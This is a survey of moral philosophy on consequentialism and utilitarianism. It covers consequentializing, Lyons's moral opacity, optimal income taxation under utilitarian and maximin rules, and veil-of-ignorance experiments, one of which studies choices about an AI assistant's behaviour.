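Schroeder thinks this creates a new problem. If an outcome is better overall when it is fitting for everyone to prefer it, then it must also be better relative to Franz. But consequentializers want to say that the single murder is better overall and worse relative to Franz. They can avoid the contradiction by saying that the better outcome overall is the one an impartial observer should prefer, and that Franz is not impartial about his own acts. Cullity's example makes this reply fairly natural, since a stranger might have no reason to care which child got the job.

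This reply gives relative goodness an ordinary meaning, but the rewritten theory then loses much of utilitarianism's appeal. Many people find it hard to see how bringing about the best outcome could be wrong. In Schroeder's case, Franz would bring about the impartially better outcome by killing, yet the rewritten theory forbids it, just as the original theory did. Consequentializers can instead claim that it is never wrong to bring about the outcome you ought to prefer. But the philosopher Benjamin Sachs points out that a deontologist can accept this too, by adopting the consequentializer's ranking of outcomes.

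Muñoz raises a related objection. He thinks people feel compelled to judge acts by their outcomes because they see acting as just producing outcomes. But anyone who says that killing one person is worse than letting five die, even though the killing has better effects, already distinguishes acts by something besides their effects. Suppose a villain can make people vanish. In one case he makes one person vanish to save five others, and in another all six are about to vanish and he saves only the five. The effects are the same, but a deontologist thinks that only the first is a killing. If that difference can matter, Muñoz sees no reason why a victim's right could not make an act wrong without first making the outcome worse.

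### The same verdicts for different reasons

In his 2011 article, Dreier argues that a deontological theory and its consequentialist counterpart are the same view in different notation, like a temperature in Celsius and in Fahrenheit. He thinks we have no grasp of what makes an outcome good that is independent of what we ought to choose. If he is right, the distinction between consequentialist and deontological theories does not matter.

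Brown uses an analogy to illustrate an objection to this kind of rewriting. If you hire someone to paint your red house blue and he builds an identical blue house next door, your own house is still red. Likewise, a consequentialist theory that agrees with a deontologist about every act is still a different theory from hers, since she may not accept its ranking of outcomes. Brown replies on the consequentializers' behalf that they can define "the good" as whatever we ought to maximize. A deontologist whose verdicts fit a ranking is then committed to that ranking being the good, even if she wouldn't ordinarily call it that.

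But the two sides can also disagree about why an act is wrong. Ross held that breaking a promise is bad only because it is wrong, while a consequentialist must say it is wrong because of how its outcome ranks. Stephen Emet, in *Agent-Relative Restrictions and Agent-Relative Value*, and later Christopher Howard argued that constraints do not fit the consequentialist order of explanation. Howard imagines that the mafia will kill five strangers unless you kill a sixth. The reason not to kill seems to come from the value of the sixth person, not from a self-indulgent preference to avoid being a killer. Portmore answers that her value and our preferences can both be part of the explanation. We owe her respect, so we ought to prefer not to kill her, and that is why killing her is wrong.

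Different reasons can matter even when the verdicts are the same. Suppose one person thinks we should maximize happiness because God wills it, and another because happiness is the only good. They agree about every act, but if they learned that God willed cruelty, the first would have to change her mind about what is right and the second would not. Rewriting theories is also just as easy in the opposite direction. Someone could turn utilitarianism into a version of Kant's ethics by saying that an act shows proper respect for humanity if and only if it maximizes happiness, but few people would conclude that Bentham was a Kantian. If a theory includes its explanation of why acts are right, two theories can differ even though they share a criterion of right action.

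Utilitarianism can be justified in more than one way. Eyal (2014), in *Non-Consequentialist Utilitarianism*, points out that Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick defined it as the view that we should promote happiness, without adding that we should do so because happiness makes outcomes good. He imagines a judge who could punish an evil assassin whom nobody else suspects. The assassin is now paralyzed, and punishing her would deter no one. The judge thinks the world would be better if the assassin got what she deserved, but frees her in the belief that compassion requires people to maximize well-being. On the classical definitions, the judge is a utilitarian but not a consequentialist. The judge and Bentham would have different reasons for maximizing well-being, but that difference doesn't affect whether "maximize the sum of well-being" picks out definite acts.

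### What utilitarians say about the good

The instruction to maximize the good rules out few theories, especially if the good can differ from person to person. Most of what distinguishes utilitarianism must therefore be its account of the good, which holds that only well-being counts, that we add it up, and that the resulting ranking is the same for everyone.

Restricting the good to well-being already excludes the rewritten theories about murder. Suppose a stranger will die either by accident or by murder, and everyone's well-being would be the same in both cases. A utilitarian has to rank the two outcomes equally. A consequentializer who counts a murder as ten deaths ranks the murder as worse, even though she also tells people to bring about the best outcome. Rescaling well-being would leave the two outcomes equal, so she has changed the meaning of "good" far more than someone who only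 does that.

Utilitarians disagree with people who accept maximin or maximax about whether to add up well-being, and consequentializing does not affect that disagreement. Maximin, maximax and leximin don't need rewriting, because each already gives everyone the same complete and transitive ranking of distributions. Utilitarians and people who accept these rules can all agree that we should bring about the best available distribution, but they disagree about whether that is A (10, 10, 10), B (4, 20, 21) or C (1, 3, 38).

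The requirement that everyone use the same ranking separates utilitarians from egoists. Egoists also care only about well-being and want as much of it as possible, but they hold that each person should do whatever is best for themselves. If each of the three people could choose among the distributions, egoists would hold that person 1 should choose A, person 2 B and person 3 C. Utilitarians would hold that all three should choose B, including person 1, who would have only 4.

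## Whether a ranking of outcomes settles which acts are right

The sum of well-being only ranks outcomes, so a further principle has to connect that ranking with acts. The obvious principle is that an act is right if no alternative has a better outcome, but some utilitarians assess rules or motives by their effects instead. *The Moral Opacity of Utilitarianism* (Lyons, 2000) argues that the idea of promoting well-being may not single out any one of these principles.

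### A guiding idea and three principles

Lyons takes what he calls the guiding utilitarian idea from Railton (1988), in *How Thinking about Character and Utilitarianism Might Lead to Rethinking the Character of Utilitarianism*. It holds that all moral assessment must ultimately rest on effects on people's well-being. Nothing in this idea says what makes an act wrong. Utilitarians have drawn several moral principles from it:

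- act utilitarianism: an act is right if no available alternative would produce more well-being;
- rule utilitarianism: an act is right if it follows the rules that would produce the most well-being if people generally conformed to them;
- motive utilitarianism: one pattern of motivation is morally better than another to the extent that it produces more well-being.

The last of these comes from *Motive utilitarianism* (Adams 1976). Ord (2008) points out in *How to be a consequentialist about everything* that someone who assesses motives in this way may leave acts unassessed, or may count an act as right when it comes from the best motives.

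Lyons uses rationing to show how the principles can give different verdicts. Suppose fuel is short, but everyone has enough because nearly everyone keeps to their ration. Ann could take an extra can without anyone noticing or going short. If she would benefit at all, an act utilitarian has to say that she should take it. A rule utilitarian will probably say that taking it is wrong, because a rule against taking extra does more good than a rule that allows it. A motive utilitarian will ask why she wants it. It is useful for people to have a strong aversion to exploiting other people's restraint, but even more useful if they can overcome it when a neighbor is freezing. The three utilitarians can disagree about whether Ann should take the can even if they agree about exactly how much well-being would result.

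Lyons proposes to choose between such principles by asking which would best promote well-being if people conformed to it. This test can count against a principle that utilitarians proposed. For example, resistance to an oppressive regime may do great good when many people join in, but a person who resists alone because the rule requires it may only make things worse. Lyons also gives two reasons to doubt that act utilitarianism passes the test, even though it requires everyone to produce as much well-being as they can.

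### Two singers

Alice and Barbara improvise together, and each can sing high or low. They sound best when Alice sings high and Barbara sings low, fairly good when they swap parts, and bad when both sing the same part. Lyons adapted the example from Allan Gibbard and gave no numbers. Regan's *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980) assigns values of 10, 6 and 0 to a case with the same structure, in which two people each decide whether to push a button.

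| | Barbara sings high | Barbara sings low |
|---|---|---|
| Alice sings high | 0 | 10 |
| Alice sings low | 6 | 0 |

Suppose that Barbara sings high. Alice can then produce 0 by singing high or 6 by singing low, so she should sing low. Given that Alice sings low, Barbara can produce 6 by singing high or 0 by singing low, so she should sing high. Each has done the best she could given what the other did, and so has conformed to act utilitarianism, but together they have produced 6 when they could have produced 10.

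Regan says that act utilitarianism is indeterminate in such cases, because there is more than one way for everyone to conform to it, and some ways produce more good than others. This can happen even when the singers know every fact and make no mistakes, so the problem is different from the principle being hard to apply. The singers also agree that 10 is better than 6 and 6 better than 0, so the indeterminacy does not come from the ranking of outcomes.

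The philosopher J. L. Mackie argued that two rational and well-meaning people who understood the situation would choose the combination with the highest value. Regan accepts that they should do this, but he objects that Mackie never derives it from act utilitarianism. If Barbara sings high for whatever reason, the principle requires Alice to sing low. The example assumes that neither can influence the other. If they could talk, Alice could suggest swapping parts, and making that suggestion would be the act with the best consequences. Regan thinks the same difficulty arises in paying taxes, voting and saving resources during a shortage, where most of the people involved never speak to each other.

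A principle that required everyone to do their part in the best overall pattern would avoid this result. Alice would sing high and Barbara low, and they would produce 10. But if Barbara sang high, Alice would still have to sing high, and they would produce 0 when Alice could have secured 6 by switching. Regan proves that no principle of the form "do the act which..." can guarantee that the people who follow it, however many there are, produce the best results they can as a group. Under his own proposal, co-operative utilitarianism, each person first finds out who else is willing and able to co-operate, then does their part in the best plan for that group, given how everyone else will behave. Alice would sing high if Barbara were willing to co-operate, and low if Barbara insisted on singing high.

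Lyons is unsure whether Regan's principle would produce more well-being than act utilitarianism in practice. Regan's proof counts only the consequences of the acts people choose, not any effects of how they choose them.

### Benefits that depend on character

Anyone who always does the best act may be unable to obtain some benefits. Adams argues that a single-minded desire to maximize utility does not generally make people happy, and he quotes Sidgwick to the same effect. In an earlier article, Railton made a similar point about love, friendship and loyalty to a group, which contribute a great deal to people's lives but sometimes lead them to do less good than they could.

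Lyons's own example is honesty. Suppose Bob is known to be so honest that people trust him with joint projects, which adds 100 units of well-being over his life. On ten occasions he tells the truth when a lie would have done 2 units more good. If he had been the sort of person who lies whenever it does more good, he would have gained 20 units from the lies but lost the 100 from the joint projects. By act utilitarian standards he acted wrongly ten times, but the result is 80 units better than if he had been someone who never acted wrongly in this way.

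An act utilitarian might answer that Bob should first have made himself honest, since that would have done the most good. Lyons agrees that this would answer the objection if Bob could become honest through a series of acts that each maximized well-being. He doubts that this is always possible, because training character takes a long time and the early steps may be worthwhile only if the person keeps going. But he treats such examples as showing only a possibility. Whether real people would do better with dispositions that sometimes lead them to violate act utilitarianism depends on facts about human psychology that the examples do not establish.

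### Combining acts, rules and character

If no principle about acts alone promotes well-being best, a principle about several kinds of thing at once might. In *Utilitarianism and Welfarism*, Sen claimed that any form of utilitarianism that works through only one kind of thing, such as acts or rules, fails to achieve the best outcome that a comprehensive form could achieve. Sen referred to an argument for this, but Lyons reports being unable to find it.

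Railton sketches a comprehensive theory called valoric utilitarianism. It first ranks acts, rules, motives, characters and institutions directly by the value they bring about, so that each is more or less "morally fortunate". These rankings come in degrees, but an act is either right or wrong, so a utilitarian who wants an account of right action needs a further step to build it from the rankings. In the rationing case, the account would somehow combine the usefulness of taking the fuel with the usefulness of Ann's attitude to taking it.

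Lyons calls the difficulty of doing this the combination problem. Even with only acts and rules to consider, the best principle would presumably tell people to follow useful rules unless breaking them does more good in the long run, and to do the most useful act unless following the rules does more good in the long run. This leaves open how to divide effort between following existing rules and promoting better ones. The answer depends on which rules a society has, how many people obey them, and how people would react to a change. Adding character makes the problem harder, because one trait can affect the usefulness of another.

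The suggestion that acting on a useful disposition should always come before doing a little more good fits what most people think about taking extra fuel, but Lyons points out that it rests on a moral judgment about fairness. Railton can rely on such judgments because he wants a form of utilitarianism that people could accept on reflection, whereas Lyons wants to know what utilitarianism implies before anyone adjusts it. Lyons concludes that utilitarianism is "morally opaque", meaning that one principle may express its guiding idea best, but we have no prospect of finding out which.

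### What would count as the best principle

Lyons also raises what he calls the representation problem, which would remain even if we knew every relevant fact. He has been assuming that the principle that best expresses the guiding idea is the one that would produce the most well-being if people conformed to it. This test has several versions:

- Everyone might have to follow the same principle, or different people might follow different ones.
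- People might have to keep to one principle for life, or change principles as circumstances change.
- The test might concern perfect conformity, or it might concern acceptance, which means a sincere effort to follow the principle with occasional lapses.

The versions can select different principles. Suppose that universal conformity to principle P would produce 100 units of well-being, and to Q, 90. P is very demanding, so if everyone accepted it and tried to live by it, the result would be 70, compared with 85 for Q. If half the population conformed to P and half to Q, the result would be 110. P is best under universal conformity, Q is best under universal acceptance, and neither is best for everyone if different people may have different principles.

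Utilitarians have given different answers. Hooker (2020), in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, explains that act consequentialists recommend to each person whatever way of making decisions would have the best results if that person adopted it. Rule consequentialists look for one set of rules that would have the best results if everyone adopted it. Lyons thinks utilitarianism's guiding idea favors neither approach. He says that if several principles express the idea equally well but disagree about which acts are right, utilitarianism is morally ambiguous as well as opaque.

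### A standard and a guide

Act utilitarians can reject Lyons's test. He selects moral principles by the effects of conforming to them, as rule utilitarians select rules. Act utilitarians can say that their principle states what makes acts right, and that it may be true even if people would be better off following something else.

Hooker describes the distinction between a criterion of rightness and a procedure for making decisions. Nearly all consequentialists think people should usually decide by following familiar rules, because calculating the effects of every act takes too long and invites mistakes and bias. If your boss asks whether you left work early yesterday, you might follow the rule against lying and admit that you did. Your answer annoys her and causes tension, while a lie would have gone unnoticed. You used the best procedure, but act consequentialists who judge by actual results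 would say you acted wrongly.

One decision procedure can be better than another even if it never leads to a right act. Hooker compares a procedure that leads to 990 acts with the best possible consequences and 10 disasters with one that leads to 1,000 acts that are each slightly worse than the best. If each disaster falls 500 units short of the best outcome and each slightly worse act falls 1 unit short, the first procedure loses 5,000 units and the second loses 1,000. An act utilitarian can recommend the second procedure while judging all 1,000 acts wrong.

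This makes act utilitarianism definite in the relevant sense. Given all the facts, including what Barbara will do, it determines which part Alice should sing. It permits the pair to end up with either 10 or 6, but a criterion can permit more than one outcome and still exclude others. However, this defense relies on the added claim that an act is right only if it is the best available. A rule utilitarian can deny that claim while accepting the same guiding idea and the same ranking of outcomes.

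### Assessing everything by its effects

Another reply is that utilitarians can assess acts, rules and character directly, without needing to combine them in one principle. Ord calls this approach global consequentialism, a name he takes from Philip Pettit and Michael Smith, and he finds versions of it in Bentham and Sidgwick. Parfit applied it even to the climate and the color of our eyes. On this view, the best character for Bob is an honest one, even though lying was the best act on those ten occasions.

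Adams thought that motive utilitarianism and act utilitarianism were incompatible as moral theories. But it is consistent to say that the best motives sometimes lead people to do something other than the best act, if "best" refers only to effects. Both Parfit and Shelly Kagan seem to reserve "right" for acts and call motives only better or worse.

The approach also helps with the representation problem. Kagan observes that rules have effects only when people teach, accept, follow or mock them. Ord therefore assesses a thing in a particular role. For example, we can ask which rule would be best for Ann to teach her children, which would be best for her to follow, and which would be best for everyone to accept. These questions may have different answers, as they did for P and Q, but each can have a definite one, and Lyons's difficulty comes from wanting a single rule to answer them all.

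It is unclear whether global consequentialism adds much to act utilitarianism. Thornley, in *Is Global Consequentialism More Expressive Than Act Consequentialism?*, considers Sarah, a doctor who secretly kills a healthy person and uses the organs to save five patients. Suppose this has the best consequences. Global consequentialists can explain our unease by saying that her act was right but her ruthless motives were wrong. Thornley replies that act consequentialists can explain it too, because such an act is evidence that Sarah has acted wrongly at other times and will do so again. Greaves (2020), in *Global consequentialism*, thinks the global view can answer the standard objections to act consequentialism, but she is unsure that it improves on simply ranking everything as better or worse. *The Ambitions of Consequentialism* instead recommends a consequentialist theory of acts alone, with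 other kinds of answer to questions about character.

### Ignorance and contingent facts

A utilitarian can also say that our not knowing an answer doesn't show that the theory lacks one. The number of people alive at noon on a particular day in 1500 is definite, though nobody will ever know it. This is a good reply to the combination problem, and Lyons accepts the distinction it depends on. It doesn't answer the representation problem, because more facts about P and Q would not tell us which test to use. Opacity also weakens a common argument for utilitarianism, that it lets people settle moral disputes by looking at the facts.

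Rawls says in *A Theory of Justice* that utilitarianism relies very heavily on "natural facts and contingencies of human life" to determine which traits of character a society should encourage, and that it gives little indication of what these traits are without detailed knowledge of the circumstances. His own theory rules out from the start a taste for seeing other people with less liberty, while a utilitarian first has to find out whether encouraging it would lower total well-being.

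Two utilitarians who accept the same principle may recommend very different ways of life because they disagree about psychology, so learning that someone is a utilitarian tells us little about which traits she would encourage. Rawls does not consider this dependence on psychology an objection in itself, and it doesn't show that utilitarianism lacks content. "Take the shortest route home" is a definite instruction although it sends people in different directions.

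### The same problem for the rivals

Regan does not assume any particular view about which consequences are good, so his argument applies to other rankings too. If 10, 6 and 0 are the levels of the worst-off person, two officials who each do their best for that person may still leave them at 6. If the numbers measure the excellence of the greatest composer, two patrons may both support the less gifted of two candidates because neither can fund a career alone. People who accept maximin or maximax also have to decide whether to assess acts, rules or motives. Motives may matter most for a Nietzschean if Leiter is right that a culture devoted to comfort leads gifted people to waste their talents.

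Rawls avoids part of the problem by applying the difference principle only to the basic structure of society. But he needs other principles to determine what individuals should do within just institutions, or when other people do not comply.

Theories of rights start with acts. If person 1 has a right to his land, persons 2 and 3 must not forge a deed to it, and neither has to know what the other will do or how to weigh rules against character. This is an advantage over utilitarianism, but it disappears if the theory only requires people to minimize violations of rights, since that again ranks outcomes. A theory of constraints must also specify how much risk to other people violates their rights and what to do when rights conflict. Ross, who weighs duties against each other by judgment, has his own combination problem. Scanlon's theory faces something like the representation problem, because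 whether people could reasonably reject a set of rules may depend on whether we imagine everyone following the rules perfectly or only trying to.

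## Where the criteria diverge over taxes, and which one people choose

A utilitarian and someone who accepts maximin may recommend the same institutions even though they disagree about what makes institutions good. This will often happen if a just economy is close-knit, as Rawls tends to assume it is. In a close-knit economy, nobody's prospects can rise or fall without everyone else's doing the same. Higher pay for engineers, for example, covers the cost of their training and encourages them to work well, and the poor benefit from what they build.

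Arrow thinks the assumption that everyone's fortunes rise and fall together is clearly false. A government can cut both income tax for the highest earners and welfare payments, which helps the rich at the expense of the poor. Equal opportunity would not prevent this, because people would still differ in luck and in what they inherit from their families. The assumption also creates a dilemma for Rawls. If it is true, maximin and maximizing the sum of well-being lead to the same policies, so the choice between them makes no practical difference. If it is false, maximin can require everyone else to make large sacrifices for a tiny benefit to the worst-off, as in Arrow's example of medical procedures that keep people barely alive.

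Most disagreements about taxes fall between these extremes. Arrow points out that an economy becomes close-knit once tax rates on the able are so high that raising them further would reduce the revenue available for the poor. At lower rates, the interests of the able and the poor conflict.

### A society where half the people can work

Suppose half the people in a society can work and the other half cannot. A worker who earns y has an effort cost of y²/200, in the same units as income. The government takes a fraction t of all earnings and shares the revenue equally among everyone. We first measure well-being as income minus effort cost.

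A worker chooses y to make (1 − t)y − y²/200 as large as possible, so she earns 100(1 − t). She pays 100t(1 − t) in tax. There is one non-worker for every worker, so each person's share of the revenue is half of this, 50t(1 − t), and non-workers have nothing else. What the worker keeps from her earnings, minus her effort cost, is 50(1 − t)². Adding her share of the revenue gives

50(1 − t)² + 50t(1 − t) = 50(1 − t)

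| Tax rate | Worker's earnings | Worker's well-being | Non-worker's well-being | Sum for one of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 1/3 | 66.7 | 33.3 | 11.1 | 44.4 |
| 1/2 | 50 | 25 | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| 3/4 | 25 | 12.5 | 9.4 | 21.9 |

Under maximin, the best tax rate is 1/2, where the non-workers have the most. Under maximax it is 0, because the workers are the best-off. Maximizing the sum also gives a rate of 0, since a unit of income benefits workers and non-workers equally and the tax discourages work. Nozick would also reject the tax, but on the grounds that the earnings belong to the workers.

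Someone who adds up the logarithms of these numbers chooses a tax rate of 1/3. She may be a prioritarian, or a utilitarian who uses a different scale for well-being. Adding up −1/u instead gives a rate of about 41 percent, and functions that give still more weight to the worst-off move the rate closer to 1/2 but never above it.

At tax rates above 50 percent, the society is close-knit. Cutting the rate from 75 to 50 percent makes everyone better off, so all these rules favor the cut. Below 50 percent, a cut helps workers and hurts non-workers, and both maximin and the plain sum can look harsh. The plain sum rejects a 10 percent tax and leaves non-workers with nothing, even though the tax would give each of them 4.5 and cost each worker 5. Maximin requires raising the rate from 49 to 50 percent, even though this gives each non-worker 0.005 and costs each worker 0.5.

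The conflict between workers and non-workers would be much milder if the government could tax people's ability to earn instead of their earnings. Suppose it charged each worker a fixed 25 and gave the money to a non-worker. The worker would still earn 100, because working less would not reduce her tax, and both people would end up with 25. Maximin and the sum of logarithms both select this arrangement, and the plain sum ranks it equal to no tax. Arrow observes that such a tax would reconcile justice with incentives if people told the truth about how much they could earn. Economists assume they would lie, but Rawls expects citizens to vote for what is just and not for what benefits them, so Arrow asks whether they would also have a duty to be honest about their abilities.

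Welfarist rules can also agree about a tax but conflict with a deontological theory. Craig and Sher (2026) find that making a tax easier to notice raises the efficiency cost of a little more equality. In the example, workers who did not notice a tax of 1/2 would still earn 100. Each would end up with 25, the same as if she had noticed the tax and worked less, but each non-worker would have 25 instead of 12.5. Maximin, the plain sum and the sum of logarithms all rank the hidden tax above the visible one. A deontologist can object that the workers work harder only because the government lets them misunderstand what they will be paid.

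### Calculated tax rates

Economists have worked out what the rules imply for societies with many levels of ability. The standard model comes from Mirrlees's 1971 paper, *An Exploration in the Theory of Optimum Income Taxation*. He assumed that people have the same preferences but differ in how much they produce per hour, and that the government can observe only their earnings. He then looked for the tax schedule that maximizes the sum of well-being, or of some function of it.

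Stern reports in *On the Specification of Models of Optimum Income Taxation* that Mirrlees found that maximizing the sum of well-being required a marginal tax rate of only 20 to 22 percent on the median person. The marginal rate is the share of the next unit of earnings paid in tax. Giving extra weight to the worse-off raised the median person's rate to 33 percent. Mirrlees admitted that he had expected utilitarianism to support high taxes. When Anthony Atkinson applied maximin to the same model, the median person's rate was about 50 percent.

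Stern thought most earlier calculations gave tax rates that were too low, because they assumed that people would exchange work for leisure more readily than studies of labor supply suggested. He measured this readiness by the elasticity of substitution, which Mirrlees had set at 1 and Stern estimated at 0.4. The table shows some of Stern's results for a simpler tax, with a single rate and an equal grant to each person from the revenue. In the middle column, an extra unit of income counts four times as much for one person as for another who has the same wage but twice the total resources.

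| Elasticity of substitution | Sum | Extra weight for the worse-off | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55% | 75% | at least 95% |
| 0.4 | 22% | 48% | 84% |
| 0.99 | 13% | 29% | 62% |

Two utilitarians who disagree about how people respond to taxes could recommend rates as different as 13 and 55 percent. But however labor supply responds, the maximin rate is much higher than the utilitarian rate, and even the lowest maximin rate in the table is above the highest utilitarian one.

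The similar figures of 22 percent from Mirrlees and Stern are a coincidence, because the two utilitarian calculations used different scales. Mirrlees measured well-being as the logarithm of the kind of number that Stern added up. Stern found it hard to interpret comparisons between such rules without some benchmark for the scale. He suggested that maximin may appeal to economists partly because the policy it selects does not depend on the scale in this way.

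Tuomala and Weinzierl (2020), in *Prioritarianism and Optimal Taxation*, simulated a range of rules between the sum and maximin. Even moderate priority for the worse-off produced about as much redistribution as maximin, while the difference between moderate priority and the plain sum was much larger. It may therefore matter more whether a government gives the worse-off any extra weight than whether it gives them absolute priority. In their main model, marginal rates under maximin fall as income rises, because maximin gives no weight to inequality among people above the bottom. The rich still pay a larger share of their total income than others do.

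The rules can also all support a conclusion that many people dislike. Stern describes Efraim Sadka's argument about the highest earner in a society. If the government stops taxing anything he earns beyond his present income, it loses no revenue, and he may choose to work more. Nobody is worse off and he may be better off, so anyone who accepts the Pareto principle should approve. But many people would find a marginal rate of zero for the richest person offensive, and Stern thinks some might still object after understanding the argument. Anyone who still objects cares about something besides how well off each individual is, perhaps the gap between rich and poor.

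### Equal sacrifice and existing taxes

The principle of equal sacrifice, a popular standard for taxation that Mill supported, holds that each taxpayer should lose the same amount of well-being. It is neither utilitarian nor a form of maximin. Suppose Ann earns $20,000, Bob earns $200,000, and the government needs $22,000. If well-being is the logarithm of income, they make equal sacrifices when each pays 10 percent, or $2,000 and $20,000. If taxes didn't affect how much people work, a utilitarian would instead take $101,000 from Bob and give $79,000 of it to Ann, leaving each with $99,000.

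Equal sacrifice measures losses from people's incomes before tax, so it gives some weight to the idea that they are entitled to what they earn. The taxes it requires also depend on the scale of well-being. If well-being is −1/u, where u is income, and Ann pays $2,000, Bob has to pay about $105,000 to make the same sacrifice.

Tuomala and Weinzierl describe a 2014 survey in which Weinzierl asked Americans to choose between a utilitarian tax policy and a less redistributive one based on equal sacrifice. A majority chose equal sacrifice. In a later survey, Weinzierl found similar support for Adam Smith's view that people should pay according to how much they benefit from the state. Emmanuel Saez and Stefanie Stantcheva also surveyed Americans and found support for a mixture of utilitarian and libertarian principles.

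Other economists start with a country's existing taxes and calculate how much weight a government would have to give to different people's gains for those taxes to be the best available. Tuomala and Weinzierl compared results from several developed countries and found that the implied weights usually fall as income rises, but too slowly to fit a prioritarian rule unless an extra dollar does nearly as much for the rich as for the poor. Under almost any assumption about how much good an extra dollar does people, the results for the United States fit only a rule that gives more weight to those with higher well-being. Americans may not accept such a rule, since existing taxes also reflect lobbying, compromise and mistakes about how taxes affect work.

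### Groups that chose a guaranteed floor

People who answer surveys about taxes usually know roughly how much they earn, which may influence their answers. In *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice*, Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey (1987) tried to recreate the veil of ignorance to test two of Rawls's predictions: that people behind it would agree unanimously on a principle, and that they would choose the difference principle.

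Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992), in *Choosing Justice*, describe the full series of experiments, which took place at universities in Manitoba, Maryland, Florida and Warsaw. Students in groups of five read about four principles for distributing income and had to pass a test on them. One of the practice problems asked them to choose among these household incomes, in dollars:

| Distribution | High | Medium high | Medium | Medium low | Low | Average, if the classes are equal in size |
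|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | 27,000 | 24,000 | 13,000 | 12,000 | 21,600 |
| 2 | 28,000 | 22,000 | 20,000 | 17,000 | 13,000 | 20,000 |
| 3 | 31,000 | 24,000 | 21,000 | 16,000 | 14,000 | 21,200 |
| 4 | 21,000 | 20,000 | 19,000 | 16,000 | 15,000 | 18,200 |

The four principles can each select a different distribution:

- the highest floor, which the researchers used for Rawls's difference principle, selects distribution 4;
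- the highest average, which they used for Harsanyi's view, selects distribution 1;
- the highest average with a guaranteed floor of, say, $13,000 selects distribution 3;
- the highest average with a gap between rich and poor of at most $15,000 selects distribution 2.

Each group then discussed the principles for an average of about 25 minutes and voted by secret ballot. If the members agreed on a principle, the researchers picked a distribution that fit it and randomly assigned each student to an income class. In the practice problems, students received $1 for every $10,000 of income. The stakes were higher in the group stage, where some groups began with a credit of $40 per member and chose how to distribute losses from it. Other groups received instructions with no mention of justice.

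Of the 81 groups that settled on a principle, about 78 percent chose the highest average with a floor, ten chose the highest average without one, and only one chose the highest floor. The results fit Rawls's first prediction much better than his second. Seven Polish groups failed to agree, but the organizers had asked them to vote after only five minutes. Groups that needed a unanimous vote always reached agreement when they could talk for as long as they liked.

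The recorded discussions suggest why a floor was so popular. One student wanted to make sure that "everyone at least has the basic things" and did not care much what happened after that. Others worried that a very high floor would weaken the incentive to work, or objected to limiting what talented or lucky people could earn. Hardly anyone thought the poorest should keep gaining no matter how much everyone else lost.

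### Rawls's mixed conceptions

Rawls had already considered the groups' favorite principle in section 49 of *A Theory of Justice*, where he discusses views he calls mixed conceptions, which keep equal liberty but give up the difference principle. One of them, restricted utility, guarantees a minimum, and another limits how unequal the distribution can be. Rawls found these views harder to argue against than utilitarianism because they protect the same liberties as his own.

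Rawls's main objection to the mixed conception is that it does not explain how to choose the minimum. In the tax example, a guaranteed minimum of 8 for non-workers leads to a tax rate of 20 percent, and a minimum of 12 leads to 40 percent. A suitable minimum can justify any rate from 0 to 50 percent. Rawls suspected that people who accept a mixed conception might raise the minimum as their society grew richer until it was close to what the difference principle requires. Nobody could then tell from their decisions which principle they were following.

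The experiments partly support this objection. Groups that chose the same principle set different floors, even at the same university. The average floor was between about $10,300 and $11,300 at the three North American universities, but $19,700 in Warsaw. A group that set its floor at $11,000 in the practice problem would have ended up with distribution 1, just as if it had chosen the highest average, because every distribution there had a higher minimum. People can therefore agree to have a floor and still disagree about much of what divides Rawls and Harsanyi.

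Rawls came to regard a view of this kind as reasonable. In the 1990s he still preferred the difference principle, but he accepted that a reasonable liberal could instead seek to improve social well-being once everyone had enough all-purpose means.

The results are also weaker evidence against utilitarianism than they seem. Harsanyi wanted to maximize average well-being, not average income. If well-being is the logarithm of income, distribution 3 has the highest average well-being of the four, so a utilitarian would make the same choice as someone who wanted a floor of $13,000. The two views differ if some people gain very little well-being from extra income, since a utilitarian could then let them fall below the floor.

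### Choices about lives

Later experiments seem to favor utilitarianism. *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good* (Huang, Greene and Bazerman, 2019) asked people to consider dilemmas behind a veil of ignorance before making an ordinary moral judgment. In the best-known dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a man off a footbridge into its path. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the six has a five in six chance of surviving if the man dies, and a one in six chance otherwise.

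People who had first reasoned this way made more utilitarian choices about the footbridge, a medical dilemma and a policy for self-driving cars. They were also more likely to give real money to the more effective of two charities. The researchers ruled out several other explanations, including that thinking about probabilities or taking other people's perspectives was enough to produce the effect.

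In the footbridge case, leximin also favors the choice they call utilitarian. If each survivor has a welfare level of 1 and each victim 0, pushing the man leads to one 0 and five 1s, while refusing leads to five 0s and one 1. Maximin ranks these outcomes equally, but leximin ranks the first higher. The main opponents of pushing are deontologists who think the man has a right not to be killed. The experiment therefore tests whether the veil weakens people's support for such rights, not whether people prefer maximizing the sum to giving priority to the worst-off.

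*Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Mitigates Self-Serving Bias*, a later study by Huang, Bernhard and colleagues, asked 414 people, and then another 1,276, which policy they would prefer for hospitals without enough ventilators if they did not know whether they were young or old. This made participants more willing to save younger patients, and older participants, who had opposed favoring the young, came to support it. Saving a 25-year-old instead of a 65-year-old usually adds more years of life and also helps the person who would otherwise have had the shorter life, so here too a utilitarian and someone who applies maximin to whole lives can both recommend the same choice.

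### Help for the worst-off or the largest harvest

In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) tested a choice where the two rules do conflict. They recruited 2,508 people online for five studies. Each participant played a tree-harvesting game in a group of four, where the other three members were computer programs. Some fields had far more trees than others, and an AI assistant could help with the harvest. The participant chose whether the assistant should collect trees for the most disadvantaged players or collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping players who already had the best fields. Some participants knew which field they had when they chose, and others did not.

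In four of the five studies, participants who did not know their field were more likely to choose help for the worst-off. In a study of 890 people, the veil multiplied the odds of this choice by 2.6, which would raise a 50 percent share to about 72 percent. References to fairness in participants' explanations predicted their choices much better than their attitudes to risk did. This is some evidence against the view that people behind a veil help the worst-off merely to insure themselves. However, participants gave their explanations after choosing, so some may have been justifying a choice they had made for another reason.

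Two of the variations make the results harder to interpret. The veil still had an effect when the researchers told participants that the other players were programs, which presumably have no well-being to protect. It had no clear effect when the researchers replaced the descriptions of the principles with the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B", leaving only charts to show what each would do. The words "most disadvantaged" may have prompted people to think about fairness, or the charts may have been too abstract to make them think about it much.

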